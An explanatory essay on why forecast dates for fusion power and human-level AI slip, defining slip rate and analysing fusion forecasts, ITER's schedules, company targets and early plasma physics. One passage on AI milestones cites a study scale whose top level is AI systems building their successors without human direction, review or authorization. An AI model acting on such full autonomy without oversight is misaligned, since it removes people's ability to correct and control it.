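# Why predicted dates for fusion power and human-level AI slip, and whether the slippage is systematic

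## What it means for a predicted date to slip

Fusion power is electricity made from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they merge. Physicists have worked towards it since the 1950s, but no plant sells it yet, and people have long joked that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. They tell the same joke about human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that match people at all kinds of mental work. If the joke is right, the predicted date moves later by about a year every year.

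A predicted date slips when it moves later as time passes. Fusion dates have slipped, on and off, for seventy years. AI dates also slipped for decades, but surveyed AI researchers moved theirs earlier between 2016 and 2024, and since 2025 some groups of forecasters have moved their dates earlier and others later. The claim in the joke therefore needs testing, which requires deciding which event each forecast is about and how to measure changes in its date.

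### The joke

Nobody seems to know who first joked that fusion power is always the same number of years away. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (May 2026) describes a failed search for the source. An early printed form is in The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* (18 September 1980), which describes fusion as a field in which "the payoff seems always to lie 20 years in the future". *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), which collects four decades of such remarks, cites a 1986 panel paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that said commercial fusion was always 25 or 30 years off. The thirty-year version appeared in BusinessWeek in 1990. Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* attributes the line there to the physicist Robert Park, who added that the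 figure now seemed to be sixty, and traces the pattern to an older joke about Brazil as the country of the future. The number has continued to vary, and *Forever 20 years away* (Brooks, 2014) used twenty.

Human-level AI is also usually said to be twenty years away. SelfAwarePatterns' *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future* (2014) took its headline from a study in which, for about sixty years, predictions had clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the expected date had been "receding at a rate of one year per year". A reader's comment under Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* listed AI, fusion and holographic storage as all twenty years away.

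Engineers also used to joke that electric rocket propulsion was always thirty years away. Turchi (2022) recalls this in *Fusion power's future* and notes that hundreds of spacecraft now use the technology. A joke like this can be true for a long time and then stop being true, so its age is poor evidence about the technology's future.

### Fusion milestones

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they merge only if they collide very fast. This requires a very hot fuel. For deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that react most readily, the National Academies give a temperature about ten times that of the sun's core. The machine must maintain that temperature long enough for a good part of the fuel to react. Fuel this hot is a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons. Some machines hold the plasma in magnetic fields, while others use lasers to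 crush a small pellet of fuel before it can fly apart. In a power plant, the heat would raise steam to turn a turbine.

People use "fusion" for several different milestones on the way to such a plant, and forecasts differ by decades depending on which one the forecaster means.

Scientific breakeven is the point at which the plasma or target releases as much fusion energy as the machine delivers to it. The gain, Q, is the energy released divided by the energy delivered, so breakeven is Q = 1. Q does not count the other energy the plant uses. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, give the record Q for magnetic fusion as 0.63, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in England set in 1997. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser in California, passed Q = 1 in December 2022.

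Ignition means that heat from the fusion reactions keeps the burn going. In a magnetic machine, ignition is well beyond breakeven, because operators could switch off the outside heating once the plasma ignites. NIF reached ignition and breakeven at the same time.

Producing net electricity is harder, because the plant must generate more electricity than the whole of it consumes. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), John Holdren, a plasma physicist and former White House science adviser, calculates how far two machines fell short. In late 2023 JET produced an average of 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. Its heating systems put 35 megawatts into the plasma, so the gain was about a third. But the machine drew some 500 megawatts of electricity, and 11.6 megawatts of fusion would have generated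 only about 7, so it fell short by a factor of about 70. NIF's best shot, in April 2025, fell short by a factor of about 80, although NIF had passed scientific breakeven more than two years earlier. Holdren reserves the phrase "true energy breakeven" for the whole-plant balance, and by that definition he writes that breakeven is still unsolved. This will seem wrong to a reader who knows only that NIF "achieved breakeven", but the two statements use different definitions.

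The milestones after net electricity are a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion electricity to the grid, and a commercial plant, the first to compete in the market. Takeda and colleagues sort their collected remarks by these two events, and a 2005 article in their table shows how far apart the predicted dates for the two can be. It gives 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant and describes commercial power as "still another fifty years away". Because the phrase can be read two ways, Takeda and colleagues entered the article twice, once as 70 years to commercial fusion (fifty after the demonstration plant) and once as 50 (fifty from the date of writing).

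Forecasters have often specified their dates more carefully than the people who quote them. In February 1968 the physicist David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to enter the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or 25 to 35 years in all. The item's headline, reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, was "Power within 30 years". The Christian Science Monitor's 1980 article gives at least three dates: laboratory ignition by the mid-1980s, an engineering test facility in full operation by 1990, and a prototype power plant perhaps by the end of the century. How late "the 1980 forecast" was depends on which of these is meant. Ignition came about 37 years after its predicted date, and the prototype plant still does not exist. Ignition was achieved with a laser, whereas the physicists of 1980 had expected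 it in a magnetic machine.

### AI milestones

Bostrom describes human-level machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many natural and abstract domains, but two people could watch the same machine and disagree about whether it fits this description. The related term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) does not help much. The World Economic Forum (2018) called human-level AI the last stop before AGI "or the same thing, depending on who you ask".

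Forecasters who want a checkable milestone have used tests. The best known is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Forecasters have also used games, and machines sometimes pass such tests sooner than predicted. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported in a headline that Google's AI had mastered the board game Go "a Decade Earlier than Expected". Tests are limited as milestones because a machine can pass one and do little else.

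Surveys of AI researchers ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about full automation of occupations, the point when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents put them decades apart, which suggests that predicted dates can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the technology.

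Automated AI research is a narrower event and has lately drawn the most attention. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, define its completion as the point at which AI systems develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorization. Their scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and they report that the leading companies expect to reach AL5 between 2027 and 2028. A system could reach AL5 and still fall short of HLMI because it might be unable to do physical work, which software research does not require. AI milestones need not come in a fixed order, as fusion milestones mostly do, so an early date for one does not imply early dates for the others.

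A predicted date has no meaning until its milestone is fixed. American Heritage quotes two famous predictions from the 1960s that differ in this respect. Herbert Simon promised machines "capable of doing any work that a man can do" by 1985. That milestone is close to HLMI, and the prediction was wrong. Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Nobody can say in which year that forecast failed, or be sure what would have counted as success.

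### Remaining time and slip rate

Two quantities describe a series of forecasts for the same milestone. The remaining time is the predicted arrival date minus the date of the prediction. The slip rate is the number of years the predicted date moves later per calendar year.

Let D(t) be the date that forecasters give in year t. Remaining time is then R(t) = D(t) − t. If D moves later by s years per year, R changes by s − 1 years per year, because the calendar uses up one year of the wait while the forecasters add s. Hence, on a graph of remaining time against the year of prediction,

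slip rate = 1 + slope.

In an invented example, engineers predict in 2000 that a power plant will open in 2030. In 2010 they predict 2035, and in 2020 they predict 2040. Remaining time falls from 30 years to 25 and then to 20, so the slope is −0.5 and the slip rate is 0.5. At each update the engineers can truthfully report that the plant is closer than ever, even though the predicted date is five years later than before. If the pattern held, remaining time would keep falling by half a year per year, so the 20 years left in 2020 would take 40 years to run out and the plant would open in 2060. In general, if R years remain and the slip rate stays at s, the wait is R/(1 − s) years, which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

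| Slope of remaining time | Slip rate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | below 0 | the date moves earlier | surveyed AI researchers, 2016 to 2024 |
| −1 | 0 | on schedule | a forecaster who keeps to one date |
| between −1 and 0 | between 0 and 1 | closer, but late | the invented plant |
| 0 | 1 | always the same distance away | the joke; Bostrom on AI |
| above 0 | above 1 | retreat | Turchi on fusion |

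The predicted date slips faster in Turchi's version than in the joke. In his sixty years around the field, he writes, the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty away when they were twenty, and so on. That is a slope of +1 and a slip rate of 2. Homi Bhabha's forecast slipped much less. In 1955, as chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, he predicted fusion electricity in a couple of decades. Modern Power Systems reports that when a journalist asked him again at the next Geneva conference, "a couple of years later", he answered, "Twenty minus two," meaning that he was on schedule. That conference took place in 1958, so his date had slipped by one year in three. The forecast was still badly wrong. A slip rate measures only how much a predicted date moves; to judge a forecast's accuracy, we have to compare it with the outcome.

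Some graphs, such as Rafelski and Steinmetz's, put the predicted date on the vertical axis. The slope is then the slip rate, and the technology is due when the predicted date equals the current year. The choice of axis affects what readers conclude. Takeda and colleagues plotted remaining time, saw it fall, and concluded that fusion was getting closer. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour rival approaches to fusion, plotted dates and concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor was not in sight. The same forecasts could support both conclusions if the slope of remaining time lay between −1 and 0.

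### Four things that pass for slippage

The most familiar kind of slip is a single broken promise. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several by private companies. Helion predicted scientific breakeven by 2017, Tri Alpha predicted a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Lockheed Martin predicted in 2014 that it would have a prototype in five years. Each shows that one forecaster was wrong once. A slip rate requires at least a second forecast of the same event. Manheimer also picked these promises because their dates had passed, so they don't show how often such promises are broken.

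A group's median forecast can also move later, and most published trends record this kind of slip. The median can move without anyone changing their mind if different people answer in different years. It also depends on what the compiler counts as a forecast. About a dozen entries in Takeda and colleagues' table are retellings of the joke that fusion is always a fixed number of years away. The table even lists a forecast of fifty years from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues reason that a writer who repeats a number probably shares the sentiment. Even if that is true, including a joke whose number never changes pulls the slope of predicted years remaining towards zero, whatever the real forecasts do.

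A predicted date can also appear to slip because the milestone has changed. If early forecasts in a series refer to demonstration plants and later ones to commercial plants, the date will seem to move decades later even if no forecaster has changed their prediction. On the longer reading of the 2005 article's figures, the apparent slip would be fifty years. A looser definition of the milestone can make the date seem to move earlier.

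Lastly, a forecast may depend on a condition that was never met, which in fusion is usually funding. A 1980 US law, discussed by Fumento (2017) in *State of the Union*, set the goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Dean, who directed magnetic fusion systems at the US Department of Energy in the 1970s, argues that fusion was ready for engineering but the government would not pay for it. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, likewise blames "sub-critical" funding. If a physicist said "twenty years, given this budget" and the budget never came, the forecast is untested and shouldn't be counted as correct. Missing funding is a weaker excuse if the forecaster didn't state the condition, and weaker still if funding had fallen short before, because a forecaster who gives a date without conditions has to allow for that.

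### What "systematic" would require

Slippage is systematic if technologies arrive later than predicted more often than they arrive earlier, across cases that were not selected for being late. Suppose each forecaster names the date by which a technology has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. If the forecasts are unbiased, about half of the arrivals should come late. In twenty independent cases, fifteen or more late arrivals would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so that many would be evidence of bias. However, forty-five remarks about fusion cannot be counted as forty-five independent cases, because the same outcome will settle them all.

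The joke fails the selection requirement because people tell it only about technologies that have not arrived. They don't tell it about computer Go, and they no longer tell it about electric propulsion. They also leave out the cautious forecasts. For example, Time magazine once reported a consensus at a physicists' meeting in New York that practical fusion power was "still decades, perhaps generations away".

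Because no fusion power plant exists yet, every fusion forecast whose date has passed was too optimistic, and none can yet be shown to have been too pessimistic. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. If one opened in 2040, his forecast would prove too pessimistic, but that error can't be counted until the reactor opens. Researchers can find errors in both directions only among forecasts for technologies whose outcomes are known.

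## What fusion forecasters predicted, from 1955 to 2026

In 1955, Homi Bhabha predicted at Geneva that fusion would supply electricity in about two decades, or around 1975. Physicists, governments and companies have since published dozens of dates for a first fusion plant. Every date that has come due has passed without a plant. Most of the remaining dates fall between 2028 and the 2050s.

### The early forecasts

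In 1968 David Rose forecast that fusion would supply power to the grid in 25 to 35 years, between 1993 and 2003. Post (1971), a physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, gave much earlier dates in *Fusion*. He expected the first applications of fusion power in the 1980s and thought its economic and environmental side would be "in full swing by 1990". For this to happen, he wrote, the next five years of research on holding the plasma had to go well, and both the research budget and engineering work had to grow. He also called himself an optimist and conceded that no experiment had yet proved fusion feasible.

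The 1980 US law that Fumento discusses set a goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. That goal is not quite a forecast, since legislators may pick a date to spur the work. But in September 1980, physicists were giving much the same date in the press for a prototype plant.

In 2018, Science News looked back at Rose's forecast and wrote that optimistic estimates put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. The most recent date from a senior physicist is slightly earlier. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

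| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | Remaining time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | fusion electricity | about 1975 | 20 |
| 1968 | Rose | power in the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1971 | Post | first applications | 1980s | 9–18 |
| 1980 | US Congress | demonstration plant | about 2000 | 20 |
| 2018 | Science News | first plants on the grid | 2040 or later | 22 or more |
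| 2026 | Cowley | net electricity from a pilot plant | late 2030s | 11–13 |

Between Bhabha's forecast and Cowley's, 71 years apart, the predicted date for a first fusion plant moved about 63 years later, a slip rate of roughly 0.9 years per year. Manheimer, who wants the United States to move money from magnetic to laser fusion, writes that the goal has seemed to recede "at least one year per year" for over sixty years, which is slightly faster than these dates support. The slippage was also uneven. Post wrote three years after Rose, but his dates were more than a decade earlier.

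These six forecasts are a poor sample because people remember Bhabha for being wrong, and the events in the table differ slightly. A laboratory milestone is a cleaner test because its outcome is known.

NIF's builders planned to open the laser in 2003 and reach ignition in 2010, and later moved the ignition date to 2012, as Fumento recounts. NIF ignited in December 2022, twelve years after the first target. Both official ignition dates were too early, but the sceptics were wrong too. Stephen Bodner, who had worked on fusion at the same laboratory, published a paper in 1995 predicting that NIF would not ignite. In 2016, six years before ignition, the US Department of Energy wrote that the question was whether the laser could ignite in its existing form, not when.

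### ITER's schedule

ITER, in southern France, will be the world's largest fusion experiment. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma. The European Union and six other members are building it, and they want it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. ITER will not send electricity to the grid. European planners intend to follow it with a demonstration power plant, DEMO, so a delay at ITER can also delay Europe's first electricity from fusion.

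The members signed their agreement in November 2006. Sources differ on the original target dates. Fumento gives 2020 for first plasma (when the machine first makes a plasma) and 2023 for full fusion. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian report that draws on The Economist, gives 2016 for completion and 2020 for the first experiments. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts the delay at about 18 years, which implies an original start in 2016.

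The later dates are better documented, because ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the project's 2016 schedule with its replacement line by line. The slip rates in the last row are calculated from those dates.

| Schedule | Start of operation | Full magnetic energy | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2016 or 2020 | – | 2023 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |
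| Slip rate, 2016 to 2024 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

ITER's start of operation slipped fastest, from 2025 to 2034, but the two dates describe different events. Under the 2016 schedule, engineers would have begun with a brief test in plain hydrogen at 100 kiloamperes, less than 1 per cent of the full plasma current, because important parts would not be ready. They would then have added the missing parts in stages. Managers have since dropped that test and plan to start a more complete machine in 2034 and run it for 27 months of research. ITER expects fusion between deuterium nuclei in 2035, about the same time as in the old schedule. The nine-year delay reported in headlines is therefore mostly the loss of a test with little scientific value. Deuterium–tritium operation, which is the same event in both schedules, slipped by four years.

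ITER's record is worse over the project's whole life. If the original start date, as of the 2006 agreement, was 2016, then in both 2006 and 2024 ITER was ten years from its planned start, a slip rate of exactly 1. If the original date was 2020, the rate is about 0.8. For deuterium–tritium operation, it is about 0.9.

Official dates also move in jumps. ITER had told the public since October 2020 that it could not make first plasma in 2025, but it did not propose a new date until June 2024. The official time remaining shrank to about a year and then rose to ten. A slip rate calculated from the official dates between 2016 and 2023 would be zero, although the managers knew for the last three of those years that the date was wrong. ITER's explanation for the delay includes the pandemic, faulty parts and planning that was "too optimistic".

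The dates set in 2024 have held so far. ITER (2026) reported after a council meeting in June that work was proceeding under that schedule. In July, according to ITER (2026), its teams installed the sixth of the nine sections of the tokamak's core almost six months early. A Ukrainian report from October, 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, says the last section is due by mid-2027 instead of December 2027, and repeats the dates of 2034, 2036 and 2039. But the schedule has been tested for only two years, and the previous one lasted about four before its managers said openly that it had failed.

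### Forty-five publications

Takeda and colleagues tried to find out what fusion researchers in general expected by searching Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for phrases such as "years away". They kept 45 publications, which they say date from 1985 to 2022, and noted how many years away each put fusion. They preferred peer-reviewed articles but also used reports, conference papers and editorials. They took the midpoint when a source gave a range, and judged from the context when it didn't say whether it meant a demonstration plant or a commercial one. Some publications gave more than one figure, so the list has 23 entries for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial plant.

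They then fitted a straight line to each group, with remaining time on the vertical axis. An asterisk in the table marks a figure that follows from their results but is not in their paper.

| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of remaining time | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| p-value against a slope of 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Standard error of the slope* | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Slip rate* | 0.75 | 0.57 |
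| p-value against a slope of −1* | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Year in which the line reaches zero* | about 2105 | about 2100 |

Takeda and colleagues swap the two slopes at one point in their text. The slopes given here match their regression results and their next sentence, and refitting the demonstration entries also gives −0.25.

Both slopes are negative, so on average researchers put fusion fewer years away as time went on. The demonstration line falls from about 30 years in 1986 to 21 in 2022, and the commercial line from 49 to about 34. But the predicted dates moved later by two decades or more, from 2016 to 2043 for a demonstration plant and from 2035 to about 2055 for a commercial plant.

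The slopes are uncertain, because the entries scatter widely. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a line through n points it follows from R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

t² = R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²), and standard error = |slope|/t.

For demonstration plants, R² is 0.0745 and n is 23, so t is 1.30 and the standard error is 0.25/1.30, or 0.19. If the remaining time had been constant, as in the joke, scatter alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 21 per cent of the time. The figure for commercial plants is 17 per cent. Neither result is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the remaining time was constant.

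The opposite hypothesis is that the forecasts were on schedule, which would give a slope of −1. The demonstration slope is nearly four standard errors from −1, which is clear evidence against the hypothesis. The commercial slope is only 1.9 standard errors away, which just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Taken at face value, the list shows that dates for demonstration plants slipped and suggests that dates for commercial plants did too, but it can't show whether they slipped by less than a year per year.

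Takeda and colleagues also fitted curves, which match the entries better than straight lines do. R² rises from 0.07 to 0.34 for demonstration plants and from 0.08 to 0.45 for commercial ones. A curve always fits at least as well as a line because it has more terms, but gains this large would be unlikely by chance (an F-test on their figures gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.003, respectively). In the fitted curves, the predicted wait peaked at 53 years in 2001 for commercial plants and at 29.2 years in 2006 for demonstration plants.

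Takeda and colleagues base their conclusion on the demonstration curve. They write that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and is 17.8 years away now. They call this accelerating progress. With 2022 as "now", those figures give predicted dates of 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by almost ten in the second, then held steady in the third. The acceleration they describe is therefore one decade without slippage. That is still a real change, and the joke doesn't account for it.

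They link the turn in commercial expectations to experiments in the late 1990s at JET and at JT-60 in Japan. They link the later turn in expectations for first power to NIF, ITER and the arrival of private companies around 2010, but admit they cannot tell from the data whether the companies caused the optimism or benefited from it.

### How far the list can be trusted

Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not design a systematic review and may have missed publications, but their entries have larger problems.

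Eleven of the 26 commercial entries are the joke itself. Without them, the slope steepens from −0.43 to −0.60, which gives a slip rate of 0.40, but the standard error grows to 0.48. The remaining 15 entries are therefore compatible both with dates that stood still and with dates that slipped a year every year, as in the joke.

The demonstration entries contain few retellings of the joke, but most are recent. Twelve of the 23 date from 2019 to 2022, and only one is from before 2000. That entry, from 1989, says fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that it may describe an old hope rather than a forecast. Because it is so far from the other points, it has a large effect on the fit. Without it, the slope goes from −0.25 to −0.57, the slip rate falls from 0.75 to 0.43, and the fitted line reaches zero in about 2056 instead of 2105. The early optimism in the demonstration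 curve also depends heavily on this remark.

Some entries are also doubtful as data:

- An article from 2020 gives 2035 as the earliest date for a burning plasma, which was then ITER's date for deuterium–tritium operation. Takeda and colleagues entered it as 15 years to a demonstration plant, although ITER will not supply a grid.
- Two articles speak of reactors in "the 2030s". One went in as 19 years away and the other as 8.
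- The same book appears twice, in its 2005 and 2012 editions, with the same promise of electricity in the grid within 30 years. Its predicted date slipped by seven years because nobody changed the sentence.

The list also has nothing from before 1985, so it omits the forecasts that made fusion's reputation. If we add the first four forecasts in the table of early forecasts to the 23 demonstration entries, taking 1985 for Post's "1980s" and the midpoint for Rose, the slope becomes −0.02, with a standard error of 0.09. The slip rate is then 0.98, which means the predicted date moves back by almost one year per year, as in the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. But this result is no more reliable than the others, because cautious early forecasts are less famous than bold ones, and including more of them would raise the early remaining times and make the slope steeper.

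The slip rate for demonstration plants therefore ranges from about 0.4 to 1, depending on which remarks the calculation includes.

### Two readings of the same kind of graph

Rafelski and Steinmetz see no conventional magnetic reactor in the foreseeable future, and they base that view on the "collective wisdom" in similar data. They took forecasts from 1986 to 2025 that others had compiled and fitted one straight line to those for demonstration plants and another to those for commercial plants.

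Extending Takeda and colleagues' straight lines leads to the same conclusion. In 2022, their line for a demonstration plant stood at 21 years away. At a slip rate of 0.75, that wait shrinks by only 0.25 years each year, so it would take 21/0.25, or about 84 years, to reach zero, and no plant would open before the next century.

Neither extrapolation deserves much weight. The demonstration curve, which fits the 23 remarks better than the line, reaches zero in about 2031. The line reaches zero in 2105, or in 2056 if we drop the remark from 1989. Because the date depends so much on the shape we fit and on a single remark, a forecast of arrival needs a basis other than the trend in past forecasts.

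Rafelski and Steinmetz apply the collective wisdom in their graph only to conventional magnetic reactors, even though the graph includes forecasts for all fusion projects and cannot be used to single out that type. They are optimistic about other approaches, and write that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039.

### Company targets

Private companies now set most of the earliest dates. Takeda and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, three out of four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that virtually every developer except Helion was still aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. A decade is too coarse a target to show slippage of a few years, because a company could have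 moved its date from 2031 to 2037 in the meantime and given the same answer.

More precise promises have done badly. Tri Alpha, now called TAE, predicted a commercial reactor by 2020 at the latest but had not produced one by then. Lockheed Martin's ten-year plan included a prototype and was to end with an operational machine small enough for a shipping container and able to power 80,000 homes. That schedule ran out in 2024. Fumento, writing in 2017, found that Lockheed had got little further than a plasma confinement experiment. When the plan came out, Ian Hutchinson of MIT had objected that physicists had long studied the confinement method without success.

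Helion, based in Washington state, has promised the earliest power plant of any company still pursuing fusion. It missed its 2017 date for scientific breakeven, and its Polaris prototype was then supposed to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Helion's first commercial plant, Orion, is meant to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

In 2026 Helion changed how it describes both machines. Its stated aim for Polaris went from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". As Neuhauser explains, Polaris can meet the new aim by turning some fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumes far more than it makes. Helion says it made the change because the industry had never defined "net electricity" well and the phrase caused confusion. That explanation has some merit, given the confusion over "breakeven". But net electricity has a plain meaning, and Helion could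 have published its own definition instead of choosing an easier milestone.

Helion has changed its prediction for Orion more subtly. Its website no longer says that the plant will begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and Helion has acknowledged that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. The earlier text already allowed for a ramp-up period, so the later date for full power is a smaller change than the possibility that "initial operations" might not include producing any electricity. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but Neuhauser could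 not establish whether that means supplying power.

Some physicists doubt that the design will ever work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's approach also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner argued that they probably won't. Helion declined to comment to Neuhauser, but it has answered both objections on its website. It argues that its machine recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it can produce fusion and collect the energy before the nuclei cool. Calculations alone can't settle the dispute. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that in February 2026 Helion, using Polaris, became the first private company to demonstrate measurable deuterium–tritium fusion.

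Investors have kept funding fusion despite the missed dates. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, TechSpot reports, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. TechSpot also cites a September 2026 interview in which ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told the Financial Times that he expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but only in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. "You cannot sell anything" from a source like that, he said. Bécoulet is not a neutral judge, because some of these companies hope to overtake ITER. But his objection is to the milestone rather than the date, since the companies could achieve what he expects and still be far from a power plant.

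Cowley makes a similar distinction and gives dates. He thinks a pilot plant in the late 2030s would need about ten years of testing, and he expects a commercial reactor around mid-century. If he is right, companies that promise commercial plants in the 2030s are more than ten years too early, although some may have a machine running by then that they can call a power plant.

Two other dates come sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a compact tokamak, expects its first plasma by 2027, according to Antena 3, and Helion's contract with Microsoft has a 2028 deadline. First plasma is an early step, as ITER's abandoned test shows, and achieving it would be little evidence that the company could generate electricity.

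Governments have also begun to name dates in the 2030s again, and reporters do not always repeat them accurately. The European Commission's first fusion strategy, published in 2026, includes two pilot facilities for the early 2030s. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities* gives 2034 in its headline as the date for the power plants themselves. UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says in its text that the aim is to create the conditions for building the first plants by that year. If no European plant is running in 2034, people may well count the strategy as a failed forecast, even though the Commission did not promise a running plant by then.

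## How each solved fusion problem exposed another

Fusion experiments improved enormously even as the predicted dates for fusion power slipped. One explanation is that each problem physicists solved exposed another they hadn't planned for. This happened most clearly in 1982. But physicists had known about some of the hardest remaining problems since the 1940s and 1950s, and had left them for later.

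### Lawson's target

In 1955 John Lawson, who worked at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell, calculated what a plasma must achieve before a fusion reactor could be useful. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his calculation to a magnetic machine that runs steadily, so that the heat entering the plasma equals the heat leaving it:

external heating + heating by fusion products = radiation + 3nTV/τ.

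Here n is the density of the plasma, T its temperature and V its volume, and 3nTV is the heat it contains. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long that much heat takes to leak out. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and stays in the plasma, heating it, while a neutron escapes with the rest.

Fusion power grows with the square of the density, because nuclei have to meet in order to fuse. Solving the balance for a chosen gain Q gives the triple product, density times temperature times confinement time, that the plasma needs:

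nTτ = 3T² / [(0.2 + 1/Q)RE/4 − C√T].

R measures how readily the nuclei react at temperature T, E is the energy released per reaction, and C√T accounts for radiation. The Lawson criterion for ignition is the case with no external heating, where Q is infinite and 1/Q is zero.

The requirement is lowest at about 14 keV (thousand electronvolts, the unit physicists use for plasma temperatures), which is some 160 million degrees. At that temperature breakeven takes a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s/m³ and ignition takes 2.9 × 10²¹. Suppose a machine holds 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a tiny fraction of the density of air. For breakeven the confinement time must be

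4.6 × 10²⁰ / (10²⁰ × 14) = 0.33 seconds,

and for ignition about 2.1 seconds. These figures assume a pure plasma with the same temperature everywhere, so a real one usually has to do better.

Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa. A magnetic machine holds a thin plasma for about a second, while a laser compresses plasma to a very high density for about a ten-billionth of a second. Temperature is less flexible, because the nuclei hardly react if the plasma is too cold.

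Lawson assumed perfect confinement and did not consider how to achieve it. So from 1955 physicists knew how well they had to confine a plasma, without knowing what would prevent them from doing it.

### The pinch and the false result of 1958

Many early machines relied on the pinch effect, in which a current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes the plasma inwards. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) reports that in Oxford in 1949 Peter Thonemann passed up to 2,000 amperes through argon in a copper ring and saw a bright channel that looked perfectly stable. He and his colleague W. T. Cowhig calculated that fusion in deuterium should be detectable at 200,000 amperes if no instabilities arose.

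Instabilities did arise in the Perhapsatron, a pinch machine at Los Alamos, in the early 1950s. Wherever a pinched plasma column narrows, the magnetic field around it strengthens and narrows it further, and wherever it bends, the field bends it more. The designers of ZETA, a much larger pinch at Harwell, added a second magnetic field to stiffen the column. This helped, and according to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), ZETA's plasmas lasted more than a millisecond, whereas earlier ones had rarely lasted more than a few microseconds.

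On 30 August 1957, ZETA produced many neutrons when its current was raised to 200,000 amperes, the level Thonemann and Cowhig had named. The following January Sir John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told 400 journalists that he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion. Lyman Spitzer, who had started the American programme, pointed out in print that the reported numbers contradicted theory. Less than four months later Harwell withdrew the claim. Instabilities had accelerated some nuclei into slower ones, and these collisions had produced the neutrons, but the plasma as a whole was too cold for fusion. Time reported that controlled fusion "may be farther away than had been hoped".

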